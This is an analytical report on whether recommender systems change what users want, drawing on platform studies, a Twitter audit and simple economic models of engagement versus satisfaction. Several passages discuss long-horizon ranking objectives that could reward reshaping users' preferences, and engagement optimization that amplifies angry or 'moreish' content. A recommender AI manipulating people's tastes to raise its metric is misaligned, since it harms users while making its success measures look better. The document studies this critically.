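# Do Recommenders Change What Users Want? Preference Shift as an Explanation for the Link Between Engagement and Satisfaction

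## The question and the terms it uses

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items a person sees on an online service, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts in a Facebook feed or the rows of films on a Netflix home page. Companies tune these systems mainly for engagement, which means recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Many companies also ask users whether they valued what they saw, and the answers tend to agree with the behavior, at least weakly. The usual explanation is that people spend more time on what they like. Another is that using a recommender every day for years may change what people like, or how they answer questions about what they like, and either change could make the behavior and the answers agree.

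### How a recommender works

Large platforms hold too many items to score every one each time somebody opens the app. Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the usual solution. A fast, rough first step narrows the items to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, and the system sorts the candidates by predicted response. Finally, the system makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific poster from filling the screen.

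A user can respond in several ways, so platforms typically add up several predictions with weights:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{user takes action } k \text{ on the item})$$

Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula had roughly this form, but also adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. A model estimated the probabilities, and engineers chose the weights. At first, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like.

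The probabilities come mostly from past behavior. The estimate for a given user and post depends on how similar users responded to similar posts, and two users count as similar mainly when they have engaged with the same things. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of over half a million videos, assuming that each video lasts twenty seconds and the user skips half of them. Each new response is added to the record and changes the next ranking. A recommender's policy is the rule that turns this history into the next set of items.

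Most of what a platform knows about its users comes from their responses to items that an earlier recommendation policy showed them.

### Engagement and reported satisfaction

Watch time is a typical measure of engagement. It is practical because it gives a number for every item shown, such as zero for a recommended YouTube video that the user ignores, or one minute for a video they click on and leave after a minute. Companies use engagement as a proxy for larger goals, such as contented users or next year's revenue, because nobody has a good way to trace a single ranking decision to those goals.

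*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven platforms. It uses "engagement" only for actions on an item and calls the choice to come back "retention". A wider sense of "engagement" that includes return visits suits this report's question better, because companies treat both actions on items and return visits as signs that users are getting something of value.

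Reported satisfaction is how satisfied users say they are when asked. According to YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". This survey covers one item, while others cover a session or the service as a whole.

Few users see a given survey, so platforms train models to predict the answers that everybody else would have given. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model of this kind whose inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of user behavior. A satisfaction score built this way will resemble engagement to some degree because of its inputs, so actual answers are better evidence than predicted ones.

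### Revealed and stated preferences

Engagement and satisfaction both depend on a person's preferences, meaning how much they value each kind of item at a given time, which nobody observes directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, with one number for each feature an item might have, and describes an item by a matching list $x_t$. The value of the item to the user is the product $u_t^{\top} x_t$, which is large when the item has much of what the user currently likes. The subscript on $u$ allows preferences to change over time.

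Economists call preferences *revealed* when they infer them from choices, and *stated* when they get them by asking. Engagement data are used to infer revealed preferences, and survey answers give stated ones. Neither is a perfect measure of what people want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on the limits of behavioral evidence. An observer cannot work out from behavior alone both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it, without some assumption about what counts as good for that person. For example, someone who keeps smoking may prefer to smoke, or may be trying to quit and failing.

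Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may want a refill or may be hoping that the host will take it away. Their model also shows when the inference from behavior does hold. Let each item give the user an average value $\bar v$ and cost them $W$, the worth of whatever else they could be doing, and let $q$ be the probability after each item that they still want more. If the user decides every step deliberately, a session lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average and yields

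$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q}$$

in total. Provided $\bar v$ exceeds $W$, a session that has grown longer because $q$ has risen means a happier user. Now add an impulsive side which, with probability $p$ after each item, goes straight on to the next one whether or not the deliberate side has had enough. Sessions can then lengthen because $p$ has risen, and the user can end up worse off.

That is a serious objection to inferring wants from behavior, but preference change is a different problem. The user in this model has conflicting wants, and those wants do not change as the platform varies its content.

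Many engineers treat surveys as the remedy. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that questionnaires measure satisfaction more accurately than behavior does. But people do not always answer honestly, and *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) warns that how people are asked strongly influences what they say they want.

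### Wanting, knowing and answering

Suppose a man watched no woodworking videos in January, but by June he watches them most evenings and gives them five stars. At least three things could explain the change.

The videos may have changed his preferences by giving him a new taste for joinery. If he would not have acquired that taste under some other policy, used as the baseline, the recommender has caused an *induced preference shift*. The definition needs a baseline because people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to any recommender.

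Or he may only have discovered videos that he would have enjoyed all along. Franklin and colleagues distinguish *conative* mental states, which concern how a person would like the world to be, from *cognitive* ones, which concern how the person takes it to be. Discovery changes cognitive states. The YouTube engineer's own stories show how hard it can be for an outsider to tell discovery from a change in preference. One is about football highlights from his youth, which he says he would never have known were available. That is discovery, and plainly a service to him. In another, the system recommended a video maker called Tyler Oakley to his daughter because viewers with similar habits watched him, and she became a big fan. Watching the videos may have changed her taste, or she may already have been disposed to like them.

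The last possibility is a *reporting shift*, a change in how people answer without a matching change in what they want. The man's standards may have slipped after months of mediocre videos, so that he now gives five stars to something he would once have given three, even though he wants the same things as before. Ratings can easily shift in this way. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) advises against treating a rating as a measurement of one true degree of preference, since the rater's perspective depends on the wording of the question, their mood, the available reference points and how long ago they consumed the item. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get any answer other than four or five on five-point scales. YouTube once offered a scale on which four of the five options were favorable, the highest being "absolutely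 outstanding".

A platform's logs would not distinguish these cases well. New wants and new knowledge both raise watch time and ratings. A pure reporting shift raises ratings without necessarily changing watch time, but in practice it could accompany either of the others. The difference still matters to the man, because if he made a discovery, the recommender served him by the preferences he had in January. If his preferences changed, his contentment in June reflects how well he is doing by his June preferences.

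### Myopic and long-horizon policies

Whether a recommender is likely to shift preferences may depend on how far ahead it is designed to optimize. A *myopic* policy picks the items with the best expected immediate response. A *long-horizon* policy aims to maximize the total response over many steps. Engineers usually build one with reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that increase its total numerical reward over time. This training can therefore favor an action because of effects that appear much later.

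The standard objective is an expected discounted sum. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write down one such objective for Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is 1 if the user comes back within a set period after the recommendation at step $t$, and 0 if not. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the policy becomes myopic, giving almost no weight to later rewards.

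Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally myopic and long-horizon optimization as a growing trend. The work at Pinterest fits that description and shows that the change is gradual, because its system falls somewhere between the two types. Reinforcement learning is hard to run in production because it needs a great deal of interaction data and must choose among an enormous number of possible items, and return visits are too rare and too delayed to learn from easily. The Pinterest team therefore rewards a recommendation for what the user does in the rest of the session, such as saving or downloading further images, because those actions predict later return. Both ordinary prediction models and reinforcement learning can use this signal. Pinterest has deployed the method in its home feed, search, related images and notifications.

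The horizon matters because users' future responses depend on their future preferences. An objective that includes next month's engagement rewards anything that raises it, which could include making a user's tastes easier to satisfy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a coauthor of the Carroll paper, is the best-known advocate of the worry that this rewards changing the user. A myopic objective doesn't reward such changes, but a myopic policy can still cause them as a by-product, because people respond to what they see.

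### What is in dispute

Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video feed, is one example. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests, trained a model on the answers and used its predictions to raise some videos in the ranking and lower others. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. Meta attributes this to a better match between videos and what people care about, which is probably most of the explanation, since the change brought up more niche videos. But viewers answered based on their interests at the time of the survey, so we can't determine from the two percentages alone whether the new ranking served interests they already had or helped create some of them.

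The question is why engagement and reported satisfaction agree when they do, whether across items or in response to a change of policy. The recommender may have served wants that users already had, or it may have partly changed their wants and their answers. Both can happen to the same person in the same week, so the dispute is about how much of the agreement each explains. Settling it requires comparing what people wanted and how they answered with what the same people would have wanted and answered under a different policy.

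Companies tend to describe users' changing tastes as independent of their recommenders. YouTube's help page on its recommendation system tells video makers that their audience's interests "will naturally evolve" and that the system adapts. Wang and colleagues treat evolving interests as a technical difficulty, because they make a fixed measure of success outdated. Interests surely do drift by themselves, but if recommenders also cause some of the drift, a system that adapts to its users is adapting in part to its own earlier effects. Standard engagement metrics would not show this. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could overwrite a user's preferences entirely and still score well, as long as the user stayed engaged. They also wrote, in 2022, that nobody had yet measured the extent of this kind of harmful influence in practice.

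The answer matters because people who run and evaluate recommenders commonly take engagement as evidence of benefit. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says that the dominant way of evaluating recommenders treats behavior as the ground truth for satisfaction. Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* (2025) calls time spent the company's "best proxy for member joy". By July 2026 the company had qualified this. Its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* says that it had used engagement as shorthand for value but that not all hours are equal.

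The inference has also come up in court. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in a case about social media addiction. According to Education Week (2026), he defended the "basic assumption" that people will use a thing more if it is valuable to them. Axios reported in *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) that the outcome could decide more than 1,500 other cases.

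People may well use a service more when they value it, but greater use does not necessarily show that they value it more. A company that doubts its engagement numbers will usually run a survey as an independent check. If the recommender has changed what people want, or how they answer, the survey is no longer independent.

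## How closely engagement tracks reported satisfaction

How well engagement and reported satisfaction agree depends on whether the comparison is across items, people, or policies. Comparing items shows whether people give higher ratings to the videos they watch longer. Comparing people shows whether the heaviest users of a service are also the most satisfied with it. Comparing policies shows whether survey scores go up when a company changes its ranking and engagement rises.

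A strong correlation in one of these comparisons implies little about the others. For example, every user might watch good videos longer than bad ones, even if the users who watch the most are the least happy with the service. A ranking change might also lengthen everyone's sessions without making any of them better. Most of the results companies publish compare items, although the companies have to choose between policies.

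### Across items

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers directly about their satisfaction. A line at the bottom of the player reads "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain while the video keeps playing. The question appears only after seven seconds of viewing or half the video. Kuaishou attaches it to about 0.5 percent of views, and viewers click on it less than 2 percent of the time, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

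Kuaishou's engineers compared viewers' engagement with the videos they rated to the same viewers' average engagement across all videos. Engagement was above average on videos marked satisfied and below average on videos marked dissatisfied. The engineers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The seven-second rule excludes videos that people skip at once from the rated group, but those videos still lower the overall average. Almost any video watched long enough to trigger the question would therefore have above-average watch time. The result for dissatisfied viewers is more convincing because their engagement was below average despite this bias.

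Cunningham and colleagues write that one platform at their workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its models' predictions of survey answers and the real answers, though some models do better. At 0.2, the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation in answers. These models use facts about the user and the item as well as engagement, so predicted engagement alone would probably do no better. A viewer's actual engagement with a video may be more informative.

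Meta has published enough about Facebook Reels to work out a similar figure. Before it built its survey model, the company inferred people's interests with heuristics. When the heuristics classed a video as a match for a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3 percent of the time. The heuristics identified 45.4 percent of the videos that viewers considered matches, and they were right about 59.5 percent of videos overall. These numbers imply that about 39 percent of the surveyed videos were matches. Guessing "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the heuristics. The correlation between the heuristics' classifications and viewers' answers is about 0.14.

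The survey model, which combines the ranking system's predictions of behavior with some new features, did much better. It was right 71.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The older heuristics therefore seem to have missed some of the information in behavior about what people say they like.

Watch time is hard to interpret partly because it depends on the video's length. Raw watch time favors long videos, and the fraction watched favors short ones. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, add that a long watch can mean enjoyment or passive viewing, and a short one can mean dislike, quick satisfaction or a search for something else. Their model for YouTube Shorts first estimates how much of a viewer's behavior is predictable from the video's length, the viewer's habits and the session. It then explains the rest with three hidden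 scores, which measure consumption, active response, and whether the response is positive or negative.

Videos that viewers liked and those they rejected differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations on the positive-or-negative score, but liked and disliked videos had about the same consumption score. Predicted viewing, adjusted for video length, was therefore almost no guide to whether someone would press like or dislike. However, people who press either button are unusual, and viewing may track satisfaction more closely among the many who press neither.

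*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta researchers, uses a larger set of answers, about 199,000 collected in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. In three separate surveys, the researchers asked viewers whether a video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it. They calculated the mutual information between the answers about coming back and each engagement signal. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

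Every mutual information value was below 0.15, which the researchers interpret as substantial independence. That may be too strong, because mutual information is on a different scale from correlation. For two normally distributed quantities, a value of 0.15 in natural-log units corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The result rules out a close relation but not a moderate one.

Answers to different survey questions do not correlate perfectly with each other either. When Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers within a type of content, the question about coming back correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest. Averaging removes much of the noise from single answers, so the correlations for individual videos are probably lower. Watch time is unlikely to predict satisfaction much better than one survey question predicts another.

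These correlations also cover only items that a recommender showed. Cunningham and colleagues explain how this kind of selection can distort the relationship between engagement and quality scores. If a system shows a post when either its predicted engagement or its quality score is high enough to make up for weakness in the other, the posts shown with low predicted engagement will tend to have high quality scores, even if the two are unrelated across all posts. When predicted survey answers are part of the ranking, the same selection can make engagement and satisfaction look less closely related than they are.

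Still, engagement does not appear to track satisfaction for some kinds of content. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts approach the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. An internal Facebook analysis found that users were less likely to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" than the average post. That rating is about social value, and a person can enjoy a post they think is bad for the world.

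Researchers can also look for the mismatch in individuals. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers used this task to identify people with a gap, defined as engaging with low-quality news but giving that category one coin or none. The task is better suited to finding such people than to measuring how strongly engagement and stated preferences correlate in general.

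### Across people

Companies publish little about whether heavy users are more satisfied with a service than light users. Most of the public research relates time spent to well-being or life satisfaction instead. In *Mindsets Matter*, Ernala, Burke and colleagues combined survey answers from 29,284 Facebook users in 15 countries with Facebook's logs of their activity. On average, people who spent more time on Facebook had slightly lower well-being. Heavier use went with lower well-being among people who thought Facebook was bad, but time spent had no significant association with well-being among those who believed it was good for them and for society.

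The relation also varies by gender. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), girls who used social media lightly or not at all were more satisfied with their lives than girls who used it heavily. Among boys, light and heavy users were both more satisfied than non-users.

These findings are only loosely relevant to satisfaction with a recommender. Someone can like Facebook and be unhappy with life, or spend more time on Facebook because life is going badly. Satisfaction with the service could well be higher among heavy users, if only because people who dislike a service tend to leave it. That correlation would not show that the average user benefits from spending another hour on the service.

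Return visits offer a more direct comparison, because a platform can see whether the people who gave good ratings come back. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would return the next day, using 28 days of past engagement, activity on the day itself, and facts about the user and the video. It was right 78 percent of the time. Adding the user's answer about how likely they were to come back raised accuracy to 83 percent. Adding the answer to the "worth your time" question or the interest question made no significant difference.

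In this comparison, the two answers add nothing to a model that already has detailed records of behavior. Satisfaction could still be related to returning, because satisfied users may already stand out in those records. The question that did help asks people to forecast their own behavior, so it measures intention more than satisfaction.

Cunningham and colleagues also heard mixed results from workshop participants. Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, while others did not. The result depended on how the survey question was worded and whether the platform counted views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

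### Across policies

Ranking by predicted engagement makes people use a service more. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, and the time those users spent fell 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the next three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day than other users. If engagement were a good guide to satisfaction, people should clearly prefer the ranked feeds.

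Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension covered each participant's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent).

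Overall, participants rated tweets from the engagement timeline 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological one. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement timeline would be rated higher than a random chronological tweet about 52 times in 100. But participants rated political tweets from the engagement timeline 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones, so under the same assumption the engagement tweet would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100.

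Answers to the other questions suggest why politics is different. Political tweets in the engagement timeline expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological timeline, and left readers 0.37 standard deviations angrier. Across all topics, the algorithm also selected more partisan tweets and more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents. People seem more likely to engage with such tweets than to say they want them.

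Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline from the ten tweets that each participant rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents and less hostility toward the participant's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated about twenty tweets one after another, which is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling. The audit collected each timeline at a single point in time, so it could not show how satisfaction changed with use. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them. These limits give little reason to think that the true overall difference is large. At the time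 of the audit, Twitter's ranking was producing much more use than a chronological feed would have, but users only slightly preferred the tweets it selected.

Reported satisfaction with a service as a whole changes even less. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula, one of its largest ranking changes, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent in a 2018 test. Other measures of satisfaction with the news feed barely changed. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." The noise could mask a real effect, but it would have to be small, since Facebook was surveying very large samples.

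Engagement and satisfaction rise together when companies train their ranking on survey answers. In a seven-day test by Kuaishou's engineers, such a system raised watch time by 0.56 percent in one part of the service and 0.46 percent in another, while their measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93 and 0.53 percent. Meta's test on Reels produced larger gains, of just over 5 percent in both engagement and high ratings. In a 14-day test on YouTube Shorts, Chang and colleagues raised a measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 percent without hurting the other metrics that YouTube monitors for damage.

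These tests do not prove that engagement tracks satisfaction in general. The engineers aimed at satisfaction, or something close to it, and found that engagement held up or improved. Aiming at engagement may not improve satisfaction, as the audit of Twitter suggests. Companies also prefer to publish their successes, and they are unlikely to launch a change that pleases users but greatly reduces watch time. Published tests will therefore show engagement and satisfaction rising together more often than a random sample of ranking changes would.

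The measured effect on engagement also depends on how long a test runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change at YouTube that demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they can easily mistake a temporary rise in engagement for a lasting one.

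### Using the sign of the correlation as a test

Engagement sometimes tracks satisfaction and sometimes doesn't, so a platform needs a way to tell which case it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues propose one based on their model of a user with an impulsive side and a deliberate side. In the model, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average and takes time worth $W$. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability $q$, and the impulsive side carries on regardless with probability $p$, which the authors call the "moreishness" of the content.

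It takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, as before, until the deliberate side has had enough. The impulsive side then keeps going for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses $W$ on each. The expected value $S$ and length $T$ of a session are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

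as long as the expected value is not negative. If it is, the deliberate side foresees this and the user never opens the app.

Take $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, and suppose that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness $p$ | Average items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
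| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

As $p$ rises, engagement triples while the user's benefit falls to zero. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits, so a platform that measured only session length would see steady growth and then a sudden collapse.

If a platform instead raises $\bar v$ and $q$, sessions get longer and the user is better off. These changes often accompany a rise in $p$, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If $\bar v$ rises by twice as much as $p$ in the example above, the user's benefit climbs from 4 to 5 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter if one short video would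 have been enough.

Session lengths alone cannot distinguish good growth from bad, so one proposal is to use surveys. Platforms collect too few answers to rank everything by them, but they may have enough to check whether engagement is a reliable guide to satisfaction. In the simplest version, a platform checks across many past changes whether those that increased engagement also increased satisfaction. It can use its behavioral data with more confidence if the correlation is positive, and should rely less on engagement if it is negative.

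In a finer version, the platform surveys people after each session and checks whether they are more satisfied after longer ones. When $q$ is greater than $p$, a very long session is probably long because the user wanted it to be, so beyond some length, satisfaction rises with session length. When $p$ is greater than $q$, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and highly moreish, and the platform might help users stop.

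The correlation across sessions and the correlation across policies can have opposite signs. With $\bar v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.5$ as before, and $p = 0.25$, longer sessions are better for the user at every length, so a survey after each session would find that satisfaction rises with engagement. Yet if the platform raises $p$ to 0.4, the average session grows from 2.3 items to 2.7 and its value to the user falls from 3.7 to 3.3. A positive correlation across sessions therefore does not guarantee that a policy that lengthens sessions is an improvement, and a company choosing between policies needs the correlation across policies.

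The evidence is weakest on how closely engagement tracks reported satisfaction. For single videos and posts, survey answers correlate modestly with the measures that platforms use to predict them, at about 0.1 to 0.4 in the figures from Meta and the workshop. Across people, the link between engagement and satisfaction with a service is largely unknown. Across policies, the link is positive when companies optimize for survey answers. On Twitter, ranking for engagement produced almost no gain in stated preference overall and a loss on political tweets. A platform would do better to apply the sign test to each kind of content separately, because a positive result for all content combined could hide a loss in politics.

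The test also relies on survey answers as a fair, if noisy, estimate of how much users benefit. A policy that made people's wants easier to satisfy could therefore pass by raising both engagement and survey scores.

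## How a change in preferences could make the two agree, and what else could

Suppose engagement and reported satisfaction have both risen a year after a company changed its recommendation policy. Simple arithmetic can separate the effect of better matching from the effect of changed preferences, but it needs numbers that a platform's logs don't contain.

### Splitting a gain in value

The product of preferences and features that Carroll and colleagues use to value a single item can also describe a whole feed, if $x$ stands for the mix of items the user consumes. Write $u_0$ and $x_0$ for the preferences and the mix at the start, and $u_T$ and $x_T$ for those at the end. The gain in value is then

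$$u_T \cdot x_T - u_0 \cdot x_0 = \underbrace{u_0 \cdot (x_T - x_0)}_{\text{better matching}} + \underbrace{(u_T - u_0) \cdot x_T}_{\text{changed preferences}}$$

The equation always holds because the right-hand side both adds and subtracts $u_0 \cdot x_T$, the value of the final feed according to the original preferences.

Suppose a woman values documentaries at 3 and prank videos at 1, so $u_0 = (3, 1)$. Her feed is half of each, $x_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$, and is worth 2 to her. A year later she values documentaries at 1 and prank videos at 5, so $u_T = (1, 5)$, and her feed is all prank videos, $x_T = (0, 1)$. It is now worth 5 to her. If she watches and rates according to value, her engagement and reported satisfaction have both gone up. By her original preferences, however, the new feed is worth only 1, so matching got worse by 1 point and the change in her preferences added 4.

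| | Old feed (half of each) | New feed (all prank videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | 2 | 1 |
| Preferences a year later | 3 | 5 |

The platform can observe only the 2 and the 5. The equation above gets from one to the other through the top right cell. It is equally valid to go through the bottom left:

$$u_T \cdot x_T - u_0 \cdot x_0 = u_T \cdot (x_T - x_0) + (u_T - u_0) \cdot x_0 = 2 + 1$$

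Judged by her later preferences, better matching contributed 2 points and the change in preferences only 1, whereas judged by her earlier preferences, the matching got worse by 1 point. The 3-point difference between the two measures of matching is $(u_T - u_0) \cdot (x_T - x_0)$, which is large when the feed and the preferences move in the same direction. We can't determine from the arithmetic which preferences ought to count. Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation, since they can weight prices by last year's shopping basket or by this year's.

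It also doesn't show that the recommender caused the change. Suppose her preferences would have drifted to $(2, 3)$ under the old policy anyway. The new feed would score 3 under those preferences, so 2 of the 4 points would come from drift and the other 2 from an induced preference shift. Carroll and colleagues make this kind of comparison at every step. They take the chosen items' value under the preferences the policy produced, subtract the items' value under the baseline preferences, and add up the differences. The first equation uses $u_0$ as the baseline, a version they call "very crude", and so attributes every change to the policy.

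If her rating is the value of the feed plus some amount for how generously she rates, an increase in generosity adds a third term, the reporting shift, to the gain in reported satisfaction. If her preferences had not changed and she had only discovered prank videos, then $(3, 1)$ was a wrong estimate of her original preferences, and the gain came from better matching.

### What a shift in preferences explains

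Engagement and ratings can be correlated across items without any change in preferences. At the start, the woman watches documentaries for longer and rates them higher because she likes them more. A year later, the same is true of prank videos. The shift in her preferences changed which videos rank high on both measures, but it did not cause the correlation, which was there from the start.

However, a shift in preferences can affect the size of the correlation. Suppose watch time and ratings both equal value plus independent noise with a variance of 4, and she sees equal numbers of each kind of video. The correlation is 0.2 with her original preferences and 0.5 with her later ones, because the two kinds of video now differ more in value to her. Anything else that strengthened her tastes would have the same effect, so a rising correlation is weak evidence that a recommender was responsible.

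When two policies are compared, a shift in preferences can make engagement and satisfaction agree where they otherwise would not. Suppose the new feed also plays each video automatically, which adds 2 to her engagement whatever she thinks of the videos. On the old feed, her engagement and satisfaction were both 2. In the first week of the new one, engagement rises to 3 and satisfaction falls to 1. The policy would fail the sign test that Kleinberg and colleagues propose, because the two moved in opposite directions. A year later, after her preferences have changed, engagement is 7 and satisfaction is 5. Both are now higher than they were on the old feed, so the policy passes the test.

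The same can happen to a whole platform over time. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe an in-feed survey at TikTok that asks people whether they liked the videos they just watched. They report that the share who answer "like" correlates strongly with the number of people using the app each day, but they don't give a figure. A gradual change in what users want could produce this correlation, but so could several other things.

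Induced shifts are a less plausible explanation for the results of short experiments. The tests at Kuaishou and YouTube Shorts in which engagement and satisfaction rose together lasted one and two weeks, which left little time for people to acquire new tastes. Years of earlier recommendations may have influenced the preferences of both groups in each test. That affects what their satisfaction means, but it doesn't explain why satisfaction rose more in one group than in the other.

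### Other explanations for the agreement

The recommender may simply have learned what people like. If it had learned the woman's original taste and shown her only documentaries, her feed would have gone from 2 to 3 even though she hadn't changed. Such learning can take months, so slow growth in engagement and satisfaction is not a sign of changing preferences. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) lists "system learning" separately from "user learning" and novelty among the reasons a product change can have different short-term and long-term effects.

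Average satisfaction and engagement also rise when unhappy users leave. Imagine 100 users, half of whom rate a service 4 and use it for 60 minutes a day, while the other half rate it 2 and use it for 20. The averages are 3 and 40 minutes. If 30 of the unhappy users quit, the averages among the rest rise to about 3.4 and 49 minutes, although nobody's preferences or habits have changed. A company can correct the engagement figure by counting absent users as zero minutes. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach for Microsoft's experiments. A missing rating has no such natural value to fill in.

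When users leave, average satisfaction and average use do not always both rise. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. If many such users left, average satisfaction could rise while average use fell.

Users who stay may still not answer satisfaction surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large Google recommender whose users answered roughly 2 percent of these surveys. Response rates were higher where ratings were higher. A survey like this overstates satisfaction, and a policy that makes satisfied users more likely to respond will also appear to raise satisfaction.

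Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the policy itself can affect who answers. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated an experiment in which the new version of a product had no effect on anyone's satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9 to 15 percent. Because willingness to respond was related to satisfaction, average satisfaction among those who answered was about 0.07 higher with the new version, which would have looked like an improvement.

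The usual correction weights each answer by the inverse of the estimated probability of getting it. An answer from someone with a 1 percent chance of replying then counts twice as much as one from someone with a 2 percent chance. The teams at Google and TikTok use this method. In Google's live test, it reduced unsatisfying experiences, especially among people who seldom answer surveys. But the weights depend on what the company has recorded about users and items. If two people look the same in the records and the happier one is more likely to reply, some of the bias remains.

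The timing of the question matters too. Someone may watch a prank video to the end, laugh and tap "like", then wish an hour later that she had gone to bed. Her watch time and her rating agree because both reflect the same moment. Yildiz and colleagues consider it an advantage to ask close to the experience, since this makes answers more valid. Asking then is a reasonable way to find out whether she enjoyed the video, but a poor way to find out whether she was glad to have spent the evening that way.

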